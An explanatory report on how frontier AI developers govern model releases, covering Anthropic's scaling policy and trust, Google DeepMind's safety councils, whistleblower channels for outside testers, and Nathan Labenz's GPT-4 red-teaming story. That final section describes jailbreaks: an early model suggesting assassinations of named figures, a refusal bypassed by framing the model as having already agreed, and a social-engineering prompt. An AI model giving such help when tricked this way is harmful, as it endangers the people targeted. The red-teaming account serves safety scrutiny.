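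The evaluator also cannot easily point to a rule that a launch would break. In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused while less careful rivals carried on, those rivals would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence of a significant lead with a model that could automate AI research, and then only while the lead lasts. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The chief executive and the RSO therefore have wide discretion in judging whether a risk is acceptable.

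### When the board and the trust must approve

Management has the final say, with one exception. A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because rivals already offer models that are about as dangerous, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trust can therefore veto decisions that rely heavily on the kind of reasoning that competitive pressure is most likely to encourage. The rule apparently dates from version 3.0 of the policy, since no later changelog entry mentions it.

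If Anthropic also considers the risk from the industry as a whole to be high in a decision of this kind, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how much the comparison influenced the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Outside evaluators who test several developers' models would be well placed to check the comparison.

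The phrase "major role" is the weak point, because Anthropic's staff write the report and the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument about rivals was essential or merely supporting. A team that wanted to avoid the extra approval could give the argument less space. The trustees would still receive the report and could dispute its classification, but only after the chief executive and the RSO had approved it.

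### How an outside review works

Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular public reviews of its Risk Reports by outside organisations, and calls this an experiment. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. A full review under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has five steps.

1. Something triggers it. Anthropic must hold a review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". It must also hold one if the trust asks, and that review can cover the whole report or only some sections.
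2. Anthropic selects the reviewers. It must consult the board and obtain the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The organisation, the individuals doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also may not be close relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.
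3. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within one week of giving it to the board and the trust. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share, or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Several reviewers can divide the report, provided that somebody outside the company sees every section.
4. The reviewers assess whether the report has enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.
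5. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

The compulsory trigger applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if such models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because of that automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two would otherwise bring. If models normally improved by a factor of nine each year, on Anthropic's measure of effective scale, the threshold would require a factor of about 81. The ability to help design a new biological weapon would not make a model meet this test, even if Anthropic had blacked out most of the report about it.

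The redaction test is easier to meet. A report counts as significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make that finding, so management can't block it. But the finding leads to a review only if the report also covers a highly capable model.

This makes the trust's right to request a review the more useful trigger for most outside warnings. Suppose an evaluator has reported that a model's biological safeguards are weak, and the Risk Report calls them strong. The trust could ask for a review of that section and could refuse to approve reviewers it thought too friendly to the company. The review need not be public, however, and the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic or the trust decides whether to publish it. A private review could still inform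 the trustees, but the evaluator might never learn of it.

Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, such as trade secrets, national security matters, or a model's architecture, cost or size. This includes concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. They are considerably freer than evaluators on OpenAI's standard terms. But if explaining a disagreement requires a confidential fact, a reviewer may only be able to describe the disagreement vaguely.

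The review also comes late. If Anthropic sends the reviewers the report a week after the board and the trust receive it, and the reviewers take the full 30 days, their comments arrive more than five weeks after the trustees get the report. When the trust must approve, it could vote before the reviewers finish, though nothing appears to stop it from waiting. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

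Most of these rights are recent. The policy's changelog dates the main changes.

| Date | Version | Change to oversight and review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | More duties for the RSO, with internal criticism and outside expert advice on risk assessments |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports as a new requirement |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clearer rules on internal feedback, and a statement that Anthropic may consider pausing in cases beyond those listed |
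| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | The trust may request reviews and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised rules for analysing individual models between Risk Reports |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Reviewers may divide a report, and Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Version 3.4 also narrowed the group of employees who see an unredacted report. Anthropic had promised it to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Fewer employees can now compare the full report with the public version and object, although 200 is still a large group.

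Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers only procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report without considering whether they should have.

### Is the trust a real check?

Critics mainly object that electing directors is very different from deciding on a release. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even once it had chosen most of the board. The prospectus doesn't appear to change this, as NDTV Profit found no direct power in it to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them with others who would. That might work in a dispute lasting months, but probably not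 in the three days before a launch.

In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trust to deal with extreme events and long-term issues, not everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For instance, the trust would make sure that leaders had reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first to market. Morley and colleagues describe the trust as an experiment that balances the trustees' independence with a close working relationship with the company. On this account the trust influences decisions in advance, rather than stopping them in an emergency, because directors know who chose them and who can remove them. That theory is reasonable, but it depends on the trustees finding out when the directors or managers have been careless.

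The trustees have a fairly strong legal right to information. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. An outside evaluator's report would rarely involve either, so the trustees could probably obtain one if they asked. But they would first have to know it existed, and the regular briefings that version 3.2 guarantees them come from the company.

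A second dispute concerns what the directors selected by the trust could do if they agreed with a warning. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, was confident that Anthropic could not have a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when directors fired Sam Altman and he returned within days. Israel pointed out that the directors selected by the trust still owe duties to stockholders. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

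Hadfield's view seems closer to the law. Directors of a public benefit corporation have legal protection if they delay a profitable model, and a board that followed a careful process could probably also replace a chief executive who refused to delay it. Anthropic now warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Its directors have the power to act on an outside warning, but it is harder to say whether they would use it, because they know each other, hold shares and rely on management's briefings.

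The most persistent criticism is that stockholders can change the trust without its consent. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend its terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make the change alone. Morley and colleagues call this last route a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees, and say that the required supermajority grows over time. Anthropic included it because it thought a new kind of institution was unlikely to be right at the first attempt.

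The lawyers' account didn't say how large the supermajority had to be. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives the threshold as 75% of certain voting shares until November 2025, or an alternative route involving majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. This is weak evidence, since an AI model checked the entry and confirmed only part of it. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, which the magazine called a "kill switch".

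The public offering seems to have reduced the danger from outside investors. Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the offering, according to Zinner, but the class of shares that Google and Amazon hold has no general voting rights. A challenge to the trust is now more likely to come from inside the company. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the founders would need the support of staff who have made such pledges. Those employees might be harder to win over than ordinary investors, but the chief executive, whose decision an evaluator may be disputing, would be one of the founders asking for their votes.

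The founders' special share will expire once enough of them have left, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on. By then Anthropic may already have built its most dangerous models. The trust's rights over outside reviews come from the RSP, so until then they are less secure than its right to elect directors. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to that policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If the board withdrew the right to request a review, the trustees could argue against it, and their strongest response would be to replace the directors who had voted for it.

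## What do Google DeepMind's safety councils decide, and do other developers have similar bodies?

Google DeepMind's two safety councils are made up of company staff and mainly advise other staff. The separate, internal Launch Review forum approves model releases. None of the bodies that review Google's models is a board committee, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). To warn someone independent of Google's management, an evaluator would need to reach the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

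### Two councils of staff

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described the Responsibility and Safety Council as a "longstanding internal review group". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chaired it. The council assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's public statement of how it intends to develop AI, and advises the teams doing the most important work. The description doesn't include a vote on launches or a point at which the council must be shown a model.

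Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which works with the other council to guard against extreme risks from powerful future systems. Most outside evaluators have a shorter-term concern, usually a model due for release within days.

Everyone named as leading these councils is an executive whose career depends on the company, unlike the members of OpenAI's SSC or Anthropic's trustees. Legg, who has worked on AI for decades, could probably judge a disputed test result faster than a part-time director or a trustee with a background in public health. But an evaluator who thinks the company is rushing a launch would be appealing to people who share responsibility for its plans.

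The councils once had a clearer role in the rules. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, required a governance body to approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. It listed the two councils and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of such bodies. That September's version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), had no governance section. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), restored one in April, but it is three sentences long and names no council. In it, Google DeepMind promises "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" but doesn't explain who can escalate a concern or to whom. In late July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed 3.1 as the newest version.

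### Who approves a Gemini model

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) gives the clearest account of who decides. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while applications built on the models go through other reviews. Google's description of the forum does not cover who sits on it or whether either safety council can overrule it.

The Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, such as by greatly helping people carry out major cyberattacks. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some risks. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to these levels.

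If a model has reached a defined capability level, Google DeepMind staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a Critical Capability Level, they must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The company can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. This could be the Launch Review forum or one of the councils, but the governance section doesn't specify which. For risks from AI that speeds up AI research or evades human control, high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval.

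If staff conclude that the model has not reached any level, the framework treats its risk as acceptable, and this extra approval doesn't apply. Many of outside evaluators' most serious findings are that a model is more capable than the developer thinks. An evaluator with such a finding would first have to persuade the staff who did the original assessment. Otherwise the model would go to the ordinary launch review with its risk treated as acceptable.

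The framework also lets Google argue that a release adds little risk because rivals' public models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's policy allows the same argument, but Anthropic then needs approval from its board and trust. Google's rules for accepting risk have no equivalent requirement.

The approval probably became relevant in autumn 2026. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that its new flagship model, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels in cyberattacks and biological information. It also could not rule out the tracked level for stealth, which concerns models that might undermine human control. thezvi says all the major developers now rely on broad judgements about a range of tests. He finds their decisions reasonable so far, but writes that "no one is willing to commit to anything". The decisions therefore depend heavily on the quality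 of the people making them, and at Google those people are hard to identify.

### The 2026 reorganisation

Google changed the leadership around these bodies in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who had run Google DeepMind, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, according to Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for both developing Gemini and the Gemini app, so one executive under Pichai now oversees the models' safety and their commercial success.

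Google also moved King's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to the company's global affairs department, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported worries inside the company that the move could make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

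According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a summary of reporting by Quartz, Google said bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products. King said her team would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and would still publish research.

A team outside the laboratory can in principle be more independent, because it no longer answers to the person launching the model. But global affairs has its own reasons to care how a finding looks to governments and the press. An outside evaluator whose contacts are on King's team may now need them to pass a warning to another department. King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council before the move, and if she still does, her team could raise warnings there through her.

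### What Alphabet's board is told

Alphabet's directors have one formal link to these questions, the AGI Futures Council. According to Google's progress report, the council consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, on topics ranging from technical safety priorities to support for ambitious scientific projects. Other forums handle individual launches. A director on the council could still ask about a particular model, and a manager could raise an outside evaluator's finding, but neither would be required to.

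The framework also requires "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review updated versions of the policy and the company's yearly assessment of whether it complied. Those bodies might include the board or one of its committees, but the directors would still be reviewing the policy, probably months after any disputed launch.

Alphabet is also a Delaware corporation, so the duty at issue in the Blue Bell case applies to its directors. The case against Blue Bell's directors was strong partly because ice cream was the company's only product. Alphabet also sells advertising, cloud computing and much else, so a court might expect less oversight of AI models from its board than from the board of a company that sells nothing else.

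### Where outside testers' findings go

Google has become more open about outside testing since the spring of 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report on it. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone testing before release (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). Google didn't answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The model card that Google published on 16 April didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers", without details. That summer British lawmakers wrote to Google asking it to name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, and to give the dates of their tests (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*,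 2025).

Google did name some of its outside evaluators for Gemini 3. Its progress report lists early access for the UK institute and assessments by Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the outside groups chose their own methods and tested a version similar to the final one. Google then compared their findings with its own, and they "informed" its conclusion that the model had reached no critical level.

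In the chemical and biological tests, outside experts found that the model might save time for technically trained users but gave little help to others, and sometimes made things worse for them. Other testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google considered both results consistent with its own, so these tests don't show how it would have handled a conflict. The process uses outside work to check internal tests, so the staff who assess capabilities handle it. If those staff disagreed with an outside tester, the tester would depend on them to describe the disagreement fairly to whoever approves the launch.

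Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In December 2025 the company also announced a broader research partnership with the UK institute that includes shared access to models, data and ideas (Google DeepMind, 2025). The institute's staff should get to know Google's researchers well, which would help with a technical concern, but a dispute over whether to launch would still have to reach the forum.

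Under the framework, Google aims to inform government authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google makes that assessment itself, so a tester who disagreed could not trigger the disclosure.

### DeepMind's outside reviewers

DeepMind once had a body of outsiders who could criticise it in public. In 2016 its health division, which built an app called Streams to alert hospital doctors to kidney injuries, appointed nine unpaid independent reviewers. They included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who chaired the panel. The reviewers could commission their own audits, and they published annual reports.

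The first report came out in July 2017, days after Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The reviewers criticised the original agreement and DeepMind's failure to engage the public sooner. In 2018 they pressed the company to explain its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, and warned about the market power it might gain.

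The reviewers could not stop a product. Their influence came from access and from the right to publish, a right that evaluators on typical confidentiality terms lack before a launch. The panel also depended on the company's structure. In November 2018 Google announced that it was taking over the Streams team, and the panel ended after a little over two years because Google considered a panel built for a British health division unsuitable for a global business.

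### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft and Meta leave release decisions to executives. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Microsoft may involve outside experts in its evaluations where it considers this appropriate.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, gives the decision to a leadership team that can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta committed not to release a model at its "high" risk level and to stop developing one at its "critical" level. Outside experts help Meta work out how someone might misuse a model.

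xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its 2025 risk policy to make individual employees responsible for particular risks. It has relied on outsiders' results in public. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) cites third-party testing to support the claim that the model could not match a human professional at carrying out cyberattacks from start to finish. The passage names neither the tester nor the person at xAI who received the findings.

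### The Deployment Safety Board

Before GPT-4 came out in 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. Its members came from the two companies, which both wanted to launch products quickly. As later events illustrated, directors may not know what an internal approval body has approved.

According to Keach Hagey's 2025 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. Hagey reported that the independent directors learned of this from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor after a board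 meeting. In 2024, Microsoft told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the joint board had not reviewed them first.

Hagey also described a later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, in which Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer denied to her having said this. In all three cases the joint board's power to approve a release was of little use, because the people who should have brought the matter to it had not done so or disagreed about whether they had to.

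The table sets these bodies beside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. For Microsoft, Meta and xAI it reflects their 2025 policies.

| Developer | Body | Insiders or outsiders | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Directors from outside management | Yes |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Insiders | No, it advises management |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Insider | Yes, deployments need the officer's approval |
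| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outsiders | Only if the decision relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Insiders | None stated, it advises |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Insiders | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Internal forum, members not listed | Yes |
| Alphabet | AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | No, it makes recommendations |
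| DeepMind Health, 2016–2018 | Independent reviewers | Outsiders | No, but they could publish criticism |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance | Insiders | Yes |
| Meta | Leadership team | Insiders | Yes |
| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | Insiders | Not specified |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Deployment Safety Board | Insiders from both companies | Yes, on paper |

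## Can an outside tester take a warning directly to one of these bodies?

An outside evaluator who wants to warn one of these bodies will usually have to go through the company's staff or know somebody on the board. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns probably covers the people it hires to test its models, but its compliance team decides whether to pass a concern to the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy is for staff. Google has said that whistleblowers can report to a board member, but that contractors can't use all of its channels. In the best-documented attempt by an outsider, Nathan Labenz took his worries about GPT-4 to an OpenAI director in 2022. He says OpenAI then dropped him from its testing programme.

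### Who counts as a whistleblower

Companies write whistleblowing policies mainly for employees, so an evaluator first has to work out whether a policy applies to it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the main developers about this and published their answers that November.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the policy public? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whom does it protect from retaliation? | Current employees and contractors | Also former employees, research collaborators, people who help whistleblowers, and suppliers with access to company systems | The same groups as Anthropic |
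| Do contractors face limits? | None listed | No | Yes, fewer reporting channels |
| Can a whistleblower report to a board member? | Yes | No answer | Yes |
| Deadlines for handling a report | None | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 |

These are the companies' own descriptions of their policies. The published table has empty cells, so some answers can be matched to companies only by their position in the table. The answers are also about a year old. A newer edition of the survey appeared in July 2026 with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of the nine companies took part and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

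An evaluation organisation could fit two of the categories that Anthropic and Google ticked: research collaborators and suppliers with system access. A freelance red-teamer would count as a contractor. None of the categories names evaluators or government institutes.

Protection from retaliation also helps an evaluator less than it helps an employee. OpenAI can't fire METR, but it can decline to invite METR back, and METR would struggle to prove the reason. Google's answers come closest to addressing this, since they list industry blacklisting and legal action among the acts its policy forbids.

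### OpenAI's hotline

In April 2024 OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a 24-hour service through which employees can report concerns anonymously. The October 2024 version of the policy covered officers, employees and "extended workers" (OpenAI, 2024). The January 2026 version adds "anyone else providing services to OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's sample contracts call an outside tester a "Supplier" and its work "Services", so an evaluator that has signed such a contract can reasonably claim to be covered. METR, which takes no payment, has a weaker claim. The British and American government institutes probably have none, and neither does a researcher who tests a public model without an agreement.

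Most findings would fit the policy's subject matter. Its examples of AI safety concerns include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards against known misuse, and gaps in red-teaming or launch processes. OpenAI prefers that people raise these concerns in ordinary meetings. Anyone who wants a concern to get more attention can go to the compliance team, directly or through the Integrity Line, which the team runs.

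The compliance team then reviews the concern with subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the SSC "as appropriate". The team checks whether the right decision-makers have enough information, which is useful when a finding has not reached them. This helps much less when the evaluator thinks well-informed people are making a mistake, because the review can end with the team confirming that they are well informed.

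OpenAI aims to acknowledge allegations of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, and it may tell the board's audit committee about serious ones. It sets no deadlines for safety concerns, and promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so an evaluator could get the faster treatment by alleging one, but it would have to accuse somebody of breaking the policies on purpose.

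The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the larger role for compliance, which replaced some of the legal team's involvement. It also noted that OpenAI does not make clear whether the subject experts come from inside or outside the company. If they are insiders, they may well be the people whose judgement the evaluator disputes.

OpenAI's survey answer about board members is hard to reconcile with this policy, which lists managers, compliance, human resources, lawyers and the Integrity Line as places to report misconduct, but not directors. The list gives only examples, so OpenAI might accept a letter to a director, but no sentence in the policy invites one. In an earlier letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI to whom its whistleblowing channels reported and whether it planned to involve independent experts in governance,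 for instance in the SSC.

### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a process for "Anthropic staff" to report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises to update the board on all reports every quarter, and to tell it promptly when it substantiates one that involves a material safety risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no part in this process.

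The word "staff" seems to exclude outside evaluators, although Anthropic's survey answers suggest otherwise. In 2025 it said that its whistleblowing policy protected contractors, collaborators and suppliers, and that contractors faced no more limits than employees. Anthropic has since published its policy on RSP noncompliance. According to AIWI, that policy is "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members" and leaves other kinds of wrongdoing to policies that were not yet public. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems might qualify, but it would have to ask, and would probably ask its contact on the testing team.

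Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public has a similar gap. It covers employees, former employees and job candidates, but not evaluators.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes other channels for outsiders. Security researchers can fill in a form or earn a bounty, including for ways around the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Users can report safety problems by email. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to take good-faith reports seriously and evaluate them promptly. These channels suit flaws that an engineer can fix. An evaluator who thinks the launch should wait needs to reach someone who can delay it, and Anthropic does not connect any of these channels to the board or the trust.

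### Google's channels

In the survey, Google listed its public Code of Conduct and several internal policies as its whistleblowing policies. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, cited Google's openness about whistleblowing as an example of progress, according to Fortune (2025).

On paper, Google offers more than its rivals. It covers credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken, accepts anonymous reports, and lets people go to regulators if it misses its own deadlines. xAI covered only breaches of the law. But Google did not specify which channels contractors lack. If the board is one of them, evaluators working as contractors cannot use the channel that matters most to them.

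It is also unclear whether a report to "a board member or board committee" would reach anyone concerned with AI. Boards commonly assign whistleblowing to the audit committee, whose members know about accounting. Google's answers do not mention the AGI Futures Council, where Alphabet's directors discuss AI risks.

### OpenAI's terms for pre-release testers

A tester's contract matters as much as the whistleblowing policy, because it determines whom the tester may talk to. OpenAI's standard terms require approval before publication. They also forbid a tester to disclose confidential information "to others" or use it for anything except the tester's services to OpenAI.

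It is unclear whether an OpenAI director counts as one of those others. Telling a company's overseers about its own model does not seem like a leak, but the SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a separate legal entity from the business that develops the models. A cautious lawyer at a small non-profit might therefore advise against writing to the committee. A sentence in the contract permitting such letters would remove the doubt.

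The terms on regulators are also unclear. The published excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A voluntary warning to a regulator falls outside that exception. Yet the policy on raising concerns says everyone it covers may report to an outside authority without notifying OpenAI first. In the survey, OpenAI said that its employment and separation agreements do not restrict disclosures to regulators, but that question did not cover testers' contracts.

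The law gives outside testers some help. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law, but releasing a model against an evaluator's advice may not be a violation. In the EU, OpenAI's policy extends its protection where whistleblower law requires it, including to suppliers and to legal entities connected with the person reporting. Going public there may also be lawful if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Evaluators in the EU may therefore be better protected than those in the United States.

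OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. An accuracy check is reasonable, since testers make mistakes, but disputes over whether a model is safe are often disputes over facts. Some restrictions also continue after launch. The contract's definition of non-public models includes unreleased versions and snapshots, so an early checkpoint that worried a tester may remain secret after a later one is released.

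OpenAI says that outside testers' results inform its deployment decisions, and it told the OECD that they inform its model review process. It publishes summaries of the results in system cards. In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it had "the final say" over those summaries, though it shows them to the evaluator before release, which gives the evaluator a chance to correct them. OpenAI makes no similar promise about the summaries that its managers and the SSC read, and the published terms do not name any body that receives a tester's report.

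### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

In 2022 Labenz led AI research at Waymark, a small OpenAI customer that makes video advertisements with AI. He told his story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. He told it first in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay on the site of his podcast, Cognitive Revolution, and at greater length in a recording that the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours included in its own podcast.

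In August 2022, OpenAI gave Waymark early access to the model that became GPT-4. Labenz was so struck by it that he asked to join any safety review, and OpenAI put him on its red team. He recalls that the team had about 30 members, only half of them active. He dropped his other work and tested the model without pay for two months, by his estimate 80 hours a week.

The first version of the model did whatever Labenz asked. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave him names. OpenAI then supplied a "safety" version, which was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It refused when he asked how to kill as many people as possible, but answered when he added a few words that made it look as though it had already agreed. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the failure, so he offered them screenshots.

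Labenz told OpenAI that he did not think GPT-4 was too dangerous to launch. He was concerned that the company's control over its models was falling behind their abilities, so the next generation might be too dangerous. He asked the staff whether OpenAI had set conditions for release and had a plan for stronger models. They told him there was a plan but they couldn't share it. He warned them that he felt he had to tell somebody more senior. They neither encouraged him nor told him not to.

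Labenz then consulted friends in AI safety research, who advised him to go to OpenAI's board rather than the press and put him in touch with a director. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but she had not used it. Labenz remembers her saying she was confident she could get access if she wanted to. He urged her to try the model herself and to look into the gap between its abilities and OpenAI's controls, and she promised to do so.

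Meanwhile another red-teamer, whom Labenz had consulted, told OpenAI's staff what Labenz was doing. The team running the programme told him in a video meeting that talking to people outside OpenAI was inappropriate, and ended his participation. When the director asked the staff about his concerns, they told her that he was not to be trusted, according to the essay. She wrote to Labenz that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would take the matter in-house, but assured him that she would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely.

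When an outsider made a serious claim, the director checked it with the people responsible for the work, which was a fairly normal response. But his complaint was about those people, and she had not used the model, so she had little independent basis for judging their answer.

All of this comes from Labenz. He names neither the director nor the staff, and he admits that his memory of the conversation may have changed with retelling. Neither account includes an on-the-record response from OpenAI or a former director. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the people involved in Altman's dismissal denied that any particular safety dispute had caused it. Labenz does not claim that his complaint caused the dismissal, though he thinks it may have had some early influence.

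There are still decent reasons to believe him. OpenAI featured Waymark on its website, so he had a commercial reason to stay quiet, and he spends much of both accounts praising OpenAI's later safety work. His description of a poorly informed board also fits Keach Hagey's later reporting on Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India.

By his account, OpenAI did reply to him privately. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote to the team that showing red-teamers such models without telling them anything could radicalise some of them. The team acknowledged the point and said it would do some things differently in future.

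Labenz had submitted a prompt that told the model to act as a criminal hacker and trick a person into revealing their mother's maiden name. He retried it on each new version of GPT-4 and reported each result. OpenAI thanked him, but the model kept complying until November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo refused the original prompt and still complied with a subtler one. The finding had reached the right technical team from the start. He thought OpenAI could have fixed the problem with modest resources but had not made it a priority.

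### What has changed since 2022

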